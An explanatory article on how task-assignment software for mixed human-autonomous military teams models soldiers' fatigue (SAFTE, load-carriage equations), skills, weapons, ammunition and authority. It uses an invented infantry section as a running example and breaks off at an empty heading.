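# Modelling people in mixed human-autonomous military teams: fatigue, weapons, skills, cognitive load and the assignment of tasks

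## What is a mixed team of people and autonomous machines, and why model the people?

A mixed team is a group of people and autonomous machines that share a mission and depend on one another's work. Researchers often call it a human-autonomy team. Soldiers are more likely to hear "human-machine integration", which the U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* explains as formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. A small team might have a few infantry soldiers, some reconnaissance drones and two wheeled robots that carry supplies. Someone has to decide repeatedly which member does what, and defence laboratories are developing software to help. The software needs a description of each member. A drone's manual and battery gauge provide most of what it needs. Describing a soldier is harder, because someone has to turn tiredness, weapons, training and mental load into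 numbers, and those numbers are less reliable.

### What makes it a team

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* defines a team by the interdependence of its members. An infantry soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these are tools because none of them has a role to coordinate with the soldier's. Scouts who each report to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team by this definition. A machine counts as a team member if it does its part with some independence and if its work and other members' work depend on each other. A drone that searches a road by itself while a machine-gunner waits for the result before moving would qualify.

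Some researchers object to calling a machine a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objection the committee discusses, thinks the word promises more than designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves people. The committee kept "teammate". It accepted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates, but expected coordination to matter more as machines became more capable. It also said that being on a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility. For assigning tasks, the choice of word matters far less than the fact that one member's work waits on another's.

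How much the machine decides for itself matters more. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) separates automation, which does a pre-programmed job in a narrow setting, from autonomy, which can adapt to situations its designers did not foresee and direct some of its own actions. In the paper's example, a pilot sets an autopilot as casually as someone picks a floor in an elevator, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but only the drone has to judge for itself when the pilot needs help.

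### Remote control, supervision and swarms

Wang and Kosowski (2019), in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, list four ways to run an unmanned machine:

- Remote control: a person steers all the time, without video or other sensor feedback from the machine.
- Teleoperation: a person steers all the time, with such feedback. (News reports usually call this remote control too.)
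- Semi-autonomous operation: a person plans the machine's mission and intervenes when necessary.
- Full autonomy: the machine, or a group of machines, finishes its mission without human intervention.

For planning purposes, mixed teams occur mostly in semi-autonomous operation. When a soldier steers a robot by hand, the robot acts only while the soldier is controlling it, so a plan cannot give the two of them separate jobs. In a purely robotic swarm, the machines coordinate among themselves and no person has a task in the plan.

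In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, in the Kharkiv region, with surveillance and minelaying drones, explosive robots and armed ground robots. It was the brigade's first uncrewed combined-arms assault. People controlled the machines remotely (Boyer, 2025, *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*), although the force may well have looked like a robot army to the Russians.

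The human's job in a semi-autonomous team is called supervisory control, a term that owes much to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor sets goals for the machines and steps in when needed, without steering each one. Wang and Kosowski break the work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. In 2026, for example, a small crew from an American artillery unit directed a robotic rocket launcher and a robotic ammunition carrier from one vehicle. The crew still made the tactical decisions, according to *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, published by DVIDS, the US military's own media service. One of the unit's officers said a section chief could "theoretically" supervise several launchers this way.

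A supervisor can work by consent, where the machine waits for approval before it acts, or by exception, where it acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action in time. Working by consent can overload the supervisor with requests, while working by exception encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Both problems come from human limits, so choosing well between the two arrangements requires studying the supervisor as well as the machine.

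### What armies are building in 2026

On October 1, 2026, Acting US Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a new command for autonomous systems and new posts for drone and robotics specialists. He also told the Army staff to work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six existing kinds of unit, from armor to engineers (Military Times, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026). Within two weeks, the Army had renamed its existing Futures and Concepts Command the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and given it the job. The Army will run trials in its largest field formations, the corps, with III Corps testing an autonomous armored reconnaissance company and V Corps an autonomous breaching company (MeriTalk, *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing*, 2026).

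The same army had just closed a 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe, less than a year after launching it. Lawmakers of both parties objected. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander in Europe, replied that the Army prefers to spread drones across all its formations, down to the squad (Military Times, *LaNeve to industry*, 2026). If it does so, there will be more mixed teams than a specialist battalion could have formed, and ordinary infantry will have to supervise machines on top of their other work.

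Project Sandhills uses a mixed team of people and autonomous machines to clear minefields and obstacles. Military Times reported that in the project's 2.0 version, at Fort Bragg, soldiers and companies used autonomous trucks, robotic breaching charges, drone swarms, mine detection and an anti-drone turret on one obstacle problem, and that the turret needed a person's authorisation to fire. Some of the hardware is fairly ordinary. In *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*, Biesecker listed a Ford pickup with self-driving software and an autonomous shotgun on a turret among the equipment at an August demonstration.

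Ukraine uses far more ground robots and gives each of them less independence. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that they carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. Most are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by two retired US soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that Military Times summarises. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes operators sitting at screens with handheld controllers. Over several kilometres of rough ground, an operator has to watch and correct the route continuously, and may lose the robot if the signal drops. VTC News' *Ukraine phát triển robot mặt đất tích hợp AI* describes developers automating the drive one stretch at a time, partly so that one person can look after more vehicles.

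Rowland and Hester conclude that a brigade cannot grow its robot force if every vehicle needs a soldier steering it. The alternative is for one person to supervise several vehicles. The number of vehicles one person can manage at a required level of performance, called fan-out, then limits the whole force. The US Army Research Laboratory put 13 soldiers through a two-week simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a next-generation rotorcraft and drones launched in flight. Encouragingly, the soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. But these are subjective ratings from one formation in a simulator, and a soldier who is missing things does not always feel overloaded.

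### What the planner works with

A planner is software that assigns tasks to the members of a team, before or during a mission. A task is a piece of work with requirements, such as a place, a deadline, a camera or a medical qualification. A trait is a measurable property of a member that is relevant to a task, such as speed, ammunition carried or a qualification. A member's state consists of the properties that change during the mission, such as fatigue, remaining ammunition or cognitive load, which is the demand that current tasks make on a person's limited mental capacity.

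An invented infantry section of four people, four reconnaissance drones and two ground carriers can serve as a running example. The planner has three tasks to assign: watching a road, resupplying an outpost, and judging engagement requests. Only a person may judge engagement requests, which are requests for permission to use force against a particular target.

| Member | Some traits | Some of the state |
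|---|---|---|
| Section leader | Authority to approve the use of force | Fatigue, cognitive load |
| Drone supervisor | Drone training | Fatigue, cognitive load, drones under supervision |
| Machine-gunner | Machine gun, ammunition carried | Fatigue, ammunition left |
| Medic | Medical qualification | Fatigue, medical supplies left |
| Reconnaissance drones (4) | Speed, camera | Battery charge, position |
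| Ground carriers (2) | Maximum load | Battery charge, cargo on board |

Suppose the planner has live data for the two bottom rows but only the traits for the people. All four drones are charged, so it sends all four to the road. The drone supervisor has not slept and is already struggling with two, so half the road goes unwatched. The plan shows no problem because the planner has no data on the supervisor's current state, and leaving fatigue out has the same effect on the plan as setting it to zero.

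### Why the people need a model

RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army of the difficulties in pairing soldiers with AI for particular combat tasks, describes how soldiers in the best small units know each other so well that one can recognise another in the dark by silhouette and gait. A good section leader with that knowledge would also notice when a soldier was stumbling, but software has this information only if somebody measures or predicts it. RAND's researchers expect lessons from civilian life to need substantial adaptation before they fit such close units.

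For a section with two robots, it is probably better to let the software plan for the machines and leave the people to their leader. This gets harder as the number of machines grows, because each one takes up some of a person's attention. A plan for the machines is then also a plan for the people, whether or not they appear in it. An American cavalry troop had a similar problem in July 2024. DVIDS's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024) reports that the troop began an exercise with two control vehicles for four robotic combat vehicles, and learned that it needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and to work across different radio nets.

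Armies would rather find such things out in a simulation, before they buy. Here Wang and Kosowski had a discouraging finding. Combat simulations, of the kind that run to the end without anyone touching them, represented the machines in detail: how they move, sense, aim and survive. They represented the human operators poorly. Wang and Kosowski therefore went through other kinds of simulation in search of ways to model an operator, and identified five human attributes that affect how well the machines perform:

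- **Trust**, the operator's attitude that the machine will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Too much of it and errors go unchecked; too little and the operator overrides good decisions.
- **Value added through intervention**, which concerns how motivated operators are to change the machine's plan and what the result gains from it, especially when the machine meets something nobody programmed it for.
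- **Cognitive workload**, or cognitive load.
- **Attention allocation and situation awareness**: how operators divide their attention, and how well they perceive what is happening, understand it and foresee what comes next.
- **Human learning**, both in what operators expect of the machine and in their skill with its controls.

The attributes act on each other. One of the models in the review, built for a single operator supervising three vehicles in a search, treats trust as a percentage that drifts toward the capability the operator perceives:

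change in trust = (perceived capability − trust) / trust change time

In an invented example, an operator trusts the machine at 80%, now sees performance worth 50%, and has a trust change time of ten minutes. Trust starts to fall by three percentage points a minute, then slows as the gap closes, reaching about 61% after ten minutes. As trust falls, the operator intervenes more often. The model assumes that interventions speed up the search but add to the operator's load, and that too much load slows the operator down. A planner that assigns a supervisor one more drone can therefore affect the supervisor's trust, how often they intervene and the speed of the search, as well as their workload.

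The evidence behind the five attributes is narrower than the list suggests. Nearly all the models came from one group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and were fitted to simulator trials, so their parameters hold for those trials. Wang and Kosowski rebuilt two of the models and got similar outputs, which confirms the arithmetic but not that soldiers behave that way. They also report that adding workload to one model corrected its over-optimistic predictions. Their broader defence of modelling such soft quantities comes from Jay Forrester, who founded this style of simulation. He argued that leaving a variable out sets its effect to zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong. That is a good reason to try modelling these quantities, but it does not show that every guess is better than zero, and readers may mistake a badly fitted number for a measurement.

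Models of teams are less developed than models of single operators. The National Academies' committee surveyed the field and judged that no effort had yet progressed to computational models of human-AI teams. The Australian review is largely consistent with this, since nearly all its models have one operator and several machines, and only one, from 2014, has two operators who help each other. The Australian agency wanted to go further, and its leaflet (DST Group, 2019) described work on a real-time picture of operators' condition that software would use to balance the load between people and many robots.

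All five attributes also describe somebody at a console. They leave out fatigue, weapons and medical training because the person in these models only supervises machines. In the invented section, the attributes would fit the drone supervisor well and the section leader in part. The planner needs other models for the machine-gunner and the medic, who can run out of ammunition or bandages, or go short of sleep.

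## How is a soldier's fatigue predicted?

A fatigue model is a formula that predicts loss of performance from sleep, time of day, time on task or physical effort. No formula handles all of these well. Armies use one family of models for sleepiness and another for the effort of marching under load. There are some good experiments on the mental tiredness of a long watch, but no validated model that predicts it. A planner that uses a single number for fatigue therefore has to combine figures of very uneven quality.

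### Sleepy, mentally tired or exhausted

Rabat, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2025) note in *Fatigue and management of warfighter mental endurance* that even scientists confuse sleepiness, mental fatigue and physical exhaustion. Sleepiness comes from too little sleep or from being awake at the wrong hour. Mental fatigue comes from prolonged mental effort, and even a well-rested person can develop it by midday. Physical exhaustion comes from muscular work. Changing tasks can reverse mental fatigue, while sleepiness mostly requires sleep.

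An athlete may be physically exhausted after a hard race without being sleepy or mentally tired. A mentally tired soldier can still manage a short all-out effort and shoot accurately, but mental tiredness can reduce endurance. In an experiment that Rabat and colleagues describe, people did worse on a cycling test after 90 minutes of demanding mental work. Their hearts, lungs and metabolism responded as usual, but the cycling felt harder. Soldiers on operations tend to be sleepy and mentally tired at once, and the combination can be much worse than either alone.

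Suppose the drone supervisor in the invented section starts missing things on the screen. Half an hour on another job may fix the problem if it comes from two hours of watching the screen, but if it comes from sleeping only four hours the night before, the supervisor will make mistakes in the other job too.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most models of sleepiness are based on the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély developed about four decades ago. Pressure to sleep builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and a separate clock in the brain, with a cycle of about 24 hours, promotes wakefulness by day and sleep by night (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005). Together, these two processes explain why someone who has stayed up all night often feels better at ten in the morning than at four, despite six more hours without sleep.

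Researchers can measure sleep pressure through the slow electrical waves of deep sleep. Borbély (2022) recounts in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* that these waves are strongest at the start of the night, decline exponentially as the night goes on, and are stronger after sleep deprivation. The two-process model has held up well, though not perfectly. Dijk (2026) reviewed 40 years of human experiments in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* and found some results that support the model and some that conflict with it.

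### SAFTE, step by step

The US military's version of Borbély's two-process model is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness). It grew out of a 1980s attempt to relate gun crews' sleep to the artillery rounds they delivered on target. *Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting* (Hursh, Redmond and colleagues, 2004) gives the equations, which add a third process, the grogginess after waking.

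The model starts from a reservoir that holds 2,880 units in a fully rested person. Being awake drains half a unit a minute, so a full reservoir would last four days. Sleep refills it faster when the reservoir is low and when the body clock favours sleep, up to a maximum rate. Sleep adds nothing in the first five minutes after each awakening, so broken sleep restores less than unbroken sleep of the same length.

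The body clock is the sum of two waves, one with a period of 24 hours and one of 12:

c = cos(2π(T − p)/24) + 0.5 cos(4π(T − p − 3)/24)

Here T is the time of day in hours and p is the peak of the 24-hour wave, 18:00 by default. The clock moves the score up or down by c × (7 + 5 × the empty share of the reservoir) percentage points, so its swings grow as sleep debt grows. Sleep inertia, the grogginess, takes off up to five points on waking and fades within two hours. The effectiveness score is then:

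effectiveness = reservoir level in % + body clock − sleep inertia

Suppose the drone supervisor normally sleeps from 22:00 to 06:00 but has to get up at 02:00. Chaiken (2005), in *A Verification and Analysis of the USAF/DOD Fatigue Model and Fatigue Management*, rebuilt the Air Force's SAFTE software from the published equations and ran this schedule. In that run, the reservoir held 2,686 units at 02:00. By 22:00 the supervisor has been awake for 20 hours and has used 600 units, which leaves 2,086, or 72.4% of capacity. The 24-hour wave peaks at 17:00 for someone with these sleeping hours, so c is 0.51 at 22:00. Because the reservoir is 27.6% empty, the body clock adds 0.51 × (7 + 5 × 0.276), or about 4.3 points. Sleep inertia wore off long before then.

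| Moment | Reservoir | Body clock | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 after a full night | 83.3% | +4.0 | 87.3% |
| 22:00 after four hours' sleep | 72.4% | +4.3 | 76.7% |
| 04:00, still awake | 66.2% | −10.6 | 55.6% |

Between 22:00 and 04:00, the extra hours awake lower the score by about six points, and the change in time of day lowers it by about fifteen. A planner that counted only hours since sleep would miss most of the drop.

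Chaiken reports 79.2% for the second row, about 3% more than the equation gives. The printed results for other hours show the same ratio, probably because the software rescales the scores so that the best hour of a normal day is 100%. The difference matters when someone sets a cut-off, because a soldier's score could be above it in the printed results but below it when calculated from the equation.

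The body clock also adjusts slowly. Hursh and colleagues allow about a day and a half per time zone for travel east and a day per zone for travel west. Adjusting to a new shift at home can take up to 2.6 times as long, because daylight and other people's routines keep shifting the body back towards its old schedule. In Chaiken's run, a person who swapped day and night needed about 31 days to adapt, and fell below 70% during that time despite sleeping eight hours a day.

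### How far to trust the score

SAFTE explained 98% of the variance in average results from a 54-hour sleep-deprivation study. The drain of about 1% per waking hour is less certain. That figure comes from an arithmetic task, and the Army's later study of 66 people on restricted sleep, which used the psychomotor vigilance test, suggested about half that. In this standard test, people press a button as fast as they can whenever a counter appears on a screen, at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, usually for ten minutes (Abe, 2025, *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos*). Hursh and colleagues could not say whether the difference in tasks or something else about the two studies caused the twofold gap.

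In the same study, participants slept three, five, seven or nine hours a night for a week, and the groups on three and five hours had still not recovered after three full nights in bed. Almost every model of the time would have predicted full recovery. Hursh's team changed SAFTE so that the reservoir shrinks during a run of short nights and grows back slowly. The revised model explained 94% of the variance, but it was tested on the data that had prompted the revision. This is probably the most useful correction in the literature for planners, since soldiers on operations have a run of bad nights far more often than a single one.

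SAFTE is one of several fatigue models. Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard based their three-process model on people's ratings of their own sleepiness, and it is now the core of Boeing's alertness monitor for airline rosters, according to Åkerstedt's *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions during 45 days* (2020) used vigilance tests from simulated space missions to compare SAFTE with three other models, all built or adapted to deal with long periods of short sleep. In *Comparison of Mathematical Model Predictions to Experimental Data of Fatigue and Performance*, Van Dongen (2004) compared six modelling teams' predictions for the same five scenarios. Åkerstedt is unsure who won such contests.

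Drugs complicate all of these models. Stimulants sustain performance in the short term but disrupt later sleep, and a model has to include both effects. Hursh's team thought it premature to include these effects in a tool for users. Morris, Sweeney and colleagues, in *Integrating Modafinil Effects Into a Biomathematical Model of Fatigue*, have since added the wakefulness drug modafinil to SAFTE and compared the result with an older experiment that used 200 mg doses.

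### The long watch

SAFTE's equations have no term for what a person does while awake. Two equally rested supervisors get the same score after five hours, even if one has been watching a drone feed and the other has been playing cards.

The experiments suggest that this gap is serious. Rabat and colleagues report that in laboratory versions of sentry duty, well-rested people made more errors after about two hours of sustained attention, and caffeine delayed this by only an hour. They link such lapses to ship collisions and convoy accidents, although in real accidents a long watch usually coincides with lost sleep and a time of night when people are less alert. Having too little to do can cause mental fatigue, as can having too much, so a soldier watching a quiet road is still at risk.

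Two hours is a rough but usable rule for planners. It comes from simulated sentry duty, so it can't be assumed to apply to a supervisor with four drones who has to make a decision every few minutes. Other models are more detailed. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024) treats a vigilance task as a series of moves between waiting and responding, with fatigue changing the odds that a move goes wrong. This approach suits vigilance tests, which have only a few states, but a section leader's work involves more.

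Sensors have not solved the problem of predicting a soldier's fatigue. Most of the eye trackers and cameras that researchers have tried detect drowsiness in drivers, and a person can be mentally exhausted without looking drowsy.

### Carrying the load

For physical effort the classic tool is the Pandolf equation of 1977, which predicts how much power a walking person burns, in watts:

M = 1.5W + 2(W + L)(L/W)² + η(W + L)(1.5V² + 0.35VG)

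W is body weight and L is the load, both in kilograms. V is speed in metres per second, G is the slope in percent, and η is a terrain factor, which is 1.2 for grass. The first term is the energy used to stand, the second is the energy used to hold up the load, and the third is the energy used to move the body and load together.

Suppose the machine-gunner weighs 80 kg, carries 40 kg including clothing, and walks across grass at 4.8 km/h (1.33 m/s). On flat ground the terms come to 120 + 60 + 384 = 564 watts. A 5% slope adds 336 watts, raising the total by 60% to 900 watts. A planner that measures routes only by distance would not account for this increase.

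Army Times' *Researchers study how much energy troops burn while walking, carrying loads* reports that the equation rests on data from six soldiers. It is still widely used. Vine, Coakley and Blacker (2020), in *Accuracy of Metabolic Cost Predictive Equations during Military Load Carriage*, tested it on 39 British infantrymen, who walked over level grass with 25 to 70 kg of equipment while bags on their backs collected the air they breathed out. The prediction was within 1% of the measured average at 4.8 km/h with 40 kg, but 29% too low at a patrol pace of 2.5 km/h with the same load. It was 10 to 11% too high at 4.8 km/h with 60 or 70 kg. Because the equation predicts too low in some conditions and too high in others, no single correction factor will remove the error.

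The US Army's replacement for the Pandolf equation is part of its Load Carriage Decision Aid. The prototype takes in the route, clothing, rucksack weight and weather, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers developing mission planning tool for Soldiers during load carriage* (2020). In *Modeling the Metabolic Costs of Heavy Military Backpacking*, Looney, Lavoie and colleagues (2021) developed its backpack equation with 30 people, 28 of them active-duty soldiers, who carried up to two-thirds of their body weight. The new equation is more accurate for standing and slow walking. It raises the load's share of body weight to the power 1.36, so predicted energy use rises faster than the load. In their trials, the Pandolf equation underestimated energy use by about 7% on average, while the new equation had almost no average error. According to Outside, adding weight to a vest takes less extra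 energy than adding it to a backpack, and the exponent for a vest is 1.21.

Recent tests mostly support the new model. *Female Energy Expenditure during Load Carriage* (2025) found it reliable for women across a wide range of conditions, except at 40°C with 60% humidity, where its estimates were roughly 7 to 10% too low. In May 2026, *Validity of energy expenditure from combined accelerometry and heart rate* reported no significant average error in overweight, sedentary adults, though agreement was only moderate.

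These equations estimate how fast a soldier uses energy, in watts, but they don't measure exhaustion. *Effects of Extreme-Duration Heavy Load Carriage on Neuromuscular Function and Locomotion* (2012) found that although a long simulated mission tired the soldiers, it had no significant effect on the energy they used to walk. A planner therefore needs a separate rule for how long a soldier can sustain a given rate. One candidate comes from Vine and colleagues, who note that above about half of a person's maximum aerobic capacity, the rate of energy use drifts upwards during long efforts. For an 80 kg soldier as fit as their average infantryman, that threshold is about 725 watts. The gunner stays below it on the flat march but exceeds it on the hill.

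### Turning a score into a plan

The simplest fatigue input for a planner is a multiplier. Trevor Dupuy, an American analyst who built combat models from military history, gave a fresh unit a factor of 1.0 and subtracted 0.05 for each consecutive day of combat, down to a minimum of 0.5. A division that has attacked for five days is therefore at 0.75. Dupuy admitted that part of this was arbitrary but, like Forrester, preferred a crude figure to none. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* reprints the rules.

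A multiplier for one person doing one job needs a model of the job. Wan and Zhou (2023), in *Predicting Human-Robot Team Performance Based on Cognitive Fatigue*, join SAFTE to Fitts' law, an old finding about aimed movements. Moving a hand to a target takes longer if the target is farther away or smaller:

time = a + b × difficulty, where difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / target width)

The constant b is the number of seconds a person needs per unit of difficulty, so a skilled operator has a low b. Wan and Zhou use a three-dimensional version for people steering a robot with an arm, and add up the difficulty of all the movements in a mission. They then let fatigue slow the work:

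difficulty completed per second = effectiveness / b

The two simulated operators' skill values, b, are averages from an earlier experiment, 7.9 for the experienced operator and 17.0 for the other. At full effectiveness, a mission with a difficulty of 1,500 would take them about 3.3 and 7.1 hours. Both start rested, at 98.5%, and the work uses up their attention, faster when more difficulty lies ahead and when the sleep reservoir is low. Without breaks, neither finishes the mission. The experienced operator reaches zero effectiveness after 2.49 hours and the other after 2.32. When the mission is split into three parts with five-minute breaks between them, the experienced operator finishes after 3.86 hours with 77% effectiveness left, while the other reaches zero after 6.45 hours without finishing.

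The idea is sound, but those hours should not go into a real plan, because rested people do not become useless in two and a half hours. Part of the error seems to come from the printed equation, which subtracts the whole accumulated loss of attention again at every time step, so a shorter step makes the modelled operator tire faster. The benefit of dividing the mission into sub-tasks is also partly an assumption, because the model computes mental demand from the difficulty still to come, and a shorter sub-task has less of it. Wan and Zhou acknowledge that many of the constants come from transport and other fields, and plan to measure them in people who operate robots.

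The slowing rule is useful even without the rest of the model. If a job with a robot arm takes the drone supervisor ten minutes at full effectiveness, it takes 10 / 0.767, or 13 minutes, at the score for 22:00 after the short night. A planner can use that time in a schedule, but it should first check that the job slows down with fatigue, since, as Chaiken points out, people may do some tasks acceptably well at both 80% and 100% effectiveness. SAFTE has a version with adjustable constants for particular tasks, but fitting those constants requires testing tired soldiers on the task.

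A planner can also use the score as a limit. *COMBAT-AFRL/711* (Morris, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes the Air Force Research Laboratory's wargame tool, which takes the lowest score a pilot reaches between 2.5 hours before a mission and two hours after it. If that score is above 78%, the mission launches. Between 70% and 78%, the tool flags the mission, which launches with a probability that the user can change. Below 70%, the mission does not launch unless someone overrules the tool. In a fictional campaign over Madagascar, every mission launched when the game did not model people. When fatigue was included, the tool flagged 25% of the missions, including about a quarter of the refuelling flights that the bombers depended on.

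Under these limits, the planner flags the supervisor at 22:00 if it uses the published equation (76.7%) but not if it uses the rescaled software (79.2%). The 70% line has some basis, as earlier work had likened that score to a blood alcohol level of 0.08% for some mental processes. But *Forecasting crew fatigue risk on international flights under different policies in China* notes that SAFTE sets no acceptable level, and that comparing scores is better than complying with thresholds. This is good advice for planners, because predicting which of two soldiers is likely to be fresher at 04:00 requires less of the model than predicting whether one of them is fit for duty. A planner can also use comparison to set an upper limit on duty hours, by running the model forward for several rosters and choosing the one whose lowest score is highest.

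A planner assigning a soldier to watch a road needs the probability that the soldier will miss something; speed hardly matters. Hursh and colleagues found that the probability of a lapse, an unusually long reaction time on the vigilance test, rises linearly with 1/effectiveness. The same drop in effectiveness therefore adds more lapses when effectiveness is already low: a fall from 70% to 60% adds about 1.7 times as many as a fall from 90% to 80%. A second watcher reduces the chance of missing something, but if both lost the same night's sleep, the reduction is smaller than multiplying their two probabilities suggests.

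### The average soldier and the one on duty

Hursh and colleagues acknowledged that SAFTE predicts the average of a group. It has no inputs for age, whether someone is a morning or evening person, or how much sleep they need, and it does not estimate how much individuals will vary around its prediction. A group average is fine for choosing a roster for a whole battalion, but the planner in the invented section has only one drone supervisor, and SAFTE could underestimate that person's fatigue if they cope badly with short nights.

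The load equations have the same weakness. For the British infantrymen carrying 40 kg at 4.8 km/h, the Pandolf equation was off by only 5 watts on average, but errors for individuals ranged over about 140 watts in either direction, nearly a quarter of the measured energy expenditure.

For sleepiness, the field evidence is mixed. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* cites a study of 1,400 rail accidents in which SAFTE scores were related to the risk of accidents from human error. According to the review *Sleep, time, and space*, predictions from a rival model, SAFE, correlated closely with airline pilots' own fatigue ratings (0.85) and less closely with their reaction times (0.57). But in October 2025 *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* reported that average SAFTE scores in Brazil fell only from about 97.8% to 93.7% as aircrew's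 ratings went from the freshest to the most fatigued point on a seven-point scale. A cut-off at 78% would hardly ever have flagged anyone. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings, since feeling tired is not the same as performing badly. Even so, the paper warns against using the scores alone to rule out fatigue, and military planners would be wise to follow that advice.

Models trained on one person's data can detect fatigue much better than a model shared by everyone, at least in sport. *Bioinformatics-Inspired IMU Stride Sequence Modeling for Fatigue Detection Using Spectral–Entropy Features* (January 2026) tested both kinds on runners, using the motion of their strides. The shared model was only modestly accurate on runners outside its training data, while the individual models were very accurate. Each person apparently tires in a consistent way, but that way differs between people.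 *Exploring the feasibility of modeling next-day fatigue and sleepiness* (June 2026), which used sleep trackers, applied the same cut-off for "fatigued" to everyone, and this did not separate people who always report more fatigue from people who were having a bad day. Comparing soldiers with their own normal level would avoid that problem, but somebody has to record that level first, and a model like the runners' needs examples of each soldier both fresh and tired.

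Even basic sleep data is hard to collect. During the exercise Talisman Sabre in 2023, 244 US sailors wore sleep trackers meant to send data to hubs around the ship, but on an average day only 30% of the trackers connected. Rabat and colleagues report substantial technical improvements in the next version, tested in 2024. The accuracy of its fatigue predictions at sea was still under evaluation in 2025.

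One proposed benchmark for any system that estimates fatigue is the judgment of an experienced sergeant. In one study, military evaluators watched four videos of a person's face and ranked them by mental fatigue. They got the whole order right 45% of the time, compared with 4% expected by chance. No machine has yet matched the sergeant at this task, so a section leader's observations may be the planner's best available measure of mental fatigue, provided the software has somewhere to enter them.

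## How are weapons and trained skills represented?

A planner needs four separate facts about a weapon: its range and effect, how much ammunition is left, who is qualified to use it, and who is authorized to use it. Merging these into one firepower score makes soldiers easy to compare, but it can lead the planner to assign a task to the wrong person.

In the invented section, the machine-gunner has the gun, 600 rounds and the training, and would probably score highest of the four people. A planner that relies on the score would assign the gunner to judge engagement requests. But the gunner has no authority to approve them, or to fire without the section leader's approval.

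| Fact | How the planner stores it | The machine-gunner | What fixes a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fixed values for reach and effect | Has the gun | A different weapon |
| Ammunition | An amount that falls with use | 600 rounds | Resupply |
| Qualification | Yes or no, a score, or a curve over time | Yes | Training, or another soldier |
| Authority | Yes or no, for a particular task and time | No | A decision by the section leader |

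Multiplying the four facts together would at least give the gunner a zero. But an empty ammunition box would also produce a zero, and the zero alone would not distinguish the two cases. The planner might therefore send a carrier with ammunition to a soldier who was only waiting for an answer on the radio.

Authority depends on the job and the moment as well as on the person, and the law limits who can hold it. Authority is easier to handle if the planner splits the work into two tasks. Judging the request requires authority, while firing requires the gun, ammunition and qualification. Planning software can express their order with a standard precedence constraint, under which firing cannot start until the judging is over. The leader may still refuse the request, so the plan also needs a branch for a refusal.

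### Running out

Earlier trait-based planners treated every trait as something a robot could never use up, according to Park, Ravichandar and Hutchinson (2026), in *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation*. A tank of chemicals was as permanent as a camera. Their own planner, TRAITS, separates exhaustible traits, which shrink with use, from inexhaustible ones, and checks them differently:

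inexhaustible: starting amount ≥ the largest demand of any single task

exhaustible: starting amount ≥ the sum of the demands of all tasks

Suppose a gunner has 600 rounds and a plan assigns them two jobs that use 400 rounds each. The gunner can't complete both, because together they need 800 rounds. A planner that treats ammunition like reach would still accept the plan, because it compares only the largest single demand, 400, with the gunner's supply.

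TRAITS also models how fast a member can supply something. Delivery time is the amount divided by the rate, so a ground carrier that pumps 10 litres of water a minute needs 20 minutes to deliver 200 litres. Two carriers with 100 litres each need only 10 minutes. A planner that uses fixed task times would not account for the time saved by sending the second carrier.

Working faster costs battery charge. In TRAITS, the current that a robot draws grows with the amount it supplies and the rate, and the drain follows Peukert's law, an old rule about batteries at high currents:

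battery use = voltage × current^p × time

The exponent p ranged from 1.01 to 1.15 in the experiments. At 1.15, a robot that doubles its current to finish in half the time uses about 11% more of its battery.

Park and colleagues compared TRAITS with two existing planners, ITAGS and CTAS, on 300 simulated warehouse problems with 5 to 25 robots and 5 to 25 tasks. All of TRAITS's plans were feasible, compared with 51.7% of ITAGS's and 63.6% of CTAS's. The test favoured TRAITS, because a feasible plan had to meet constraints that only TRAITS models. But every team had enough resources for its tasks, so the other planners' failures show how often ignoring consumption, rates and batteries led to an infeasible plan. TRAITS took 201 seconds on average and ITAGS took 31, a difference that could matter a great deal during a mission, though hardly at all when planning the evening before.

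There are no weapons or people in these experiments, although the US Army Research Laboratory paid for part of the work. Two simplifications would cause trouble in the field. TRAITS caps each exhaustible trait at its starting amount, so a plan cannot include resupply, which is the ground carriers' whole job. It also requires advance knowledge of how much each task will use. Suppose the gunner's two jobs each use 250 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 100. A plan based on these averages leaves 100 rounds to spare, but if the two amounts are independent and normally distributed, the gunner runs out about one time in four.

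### A certificate or a score

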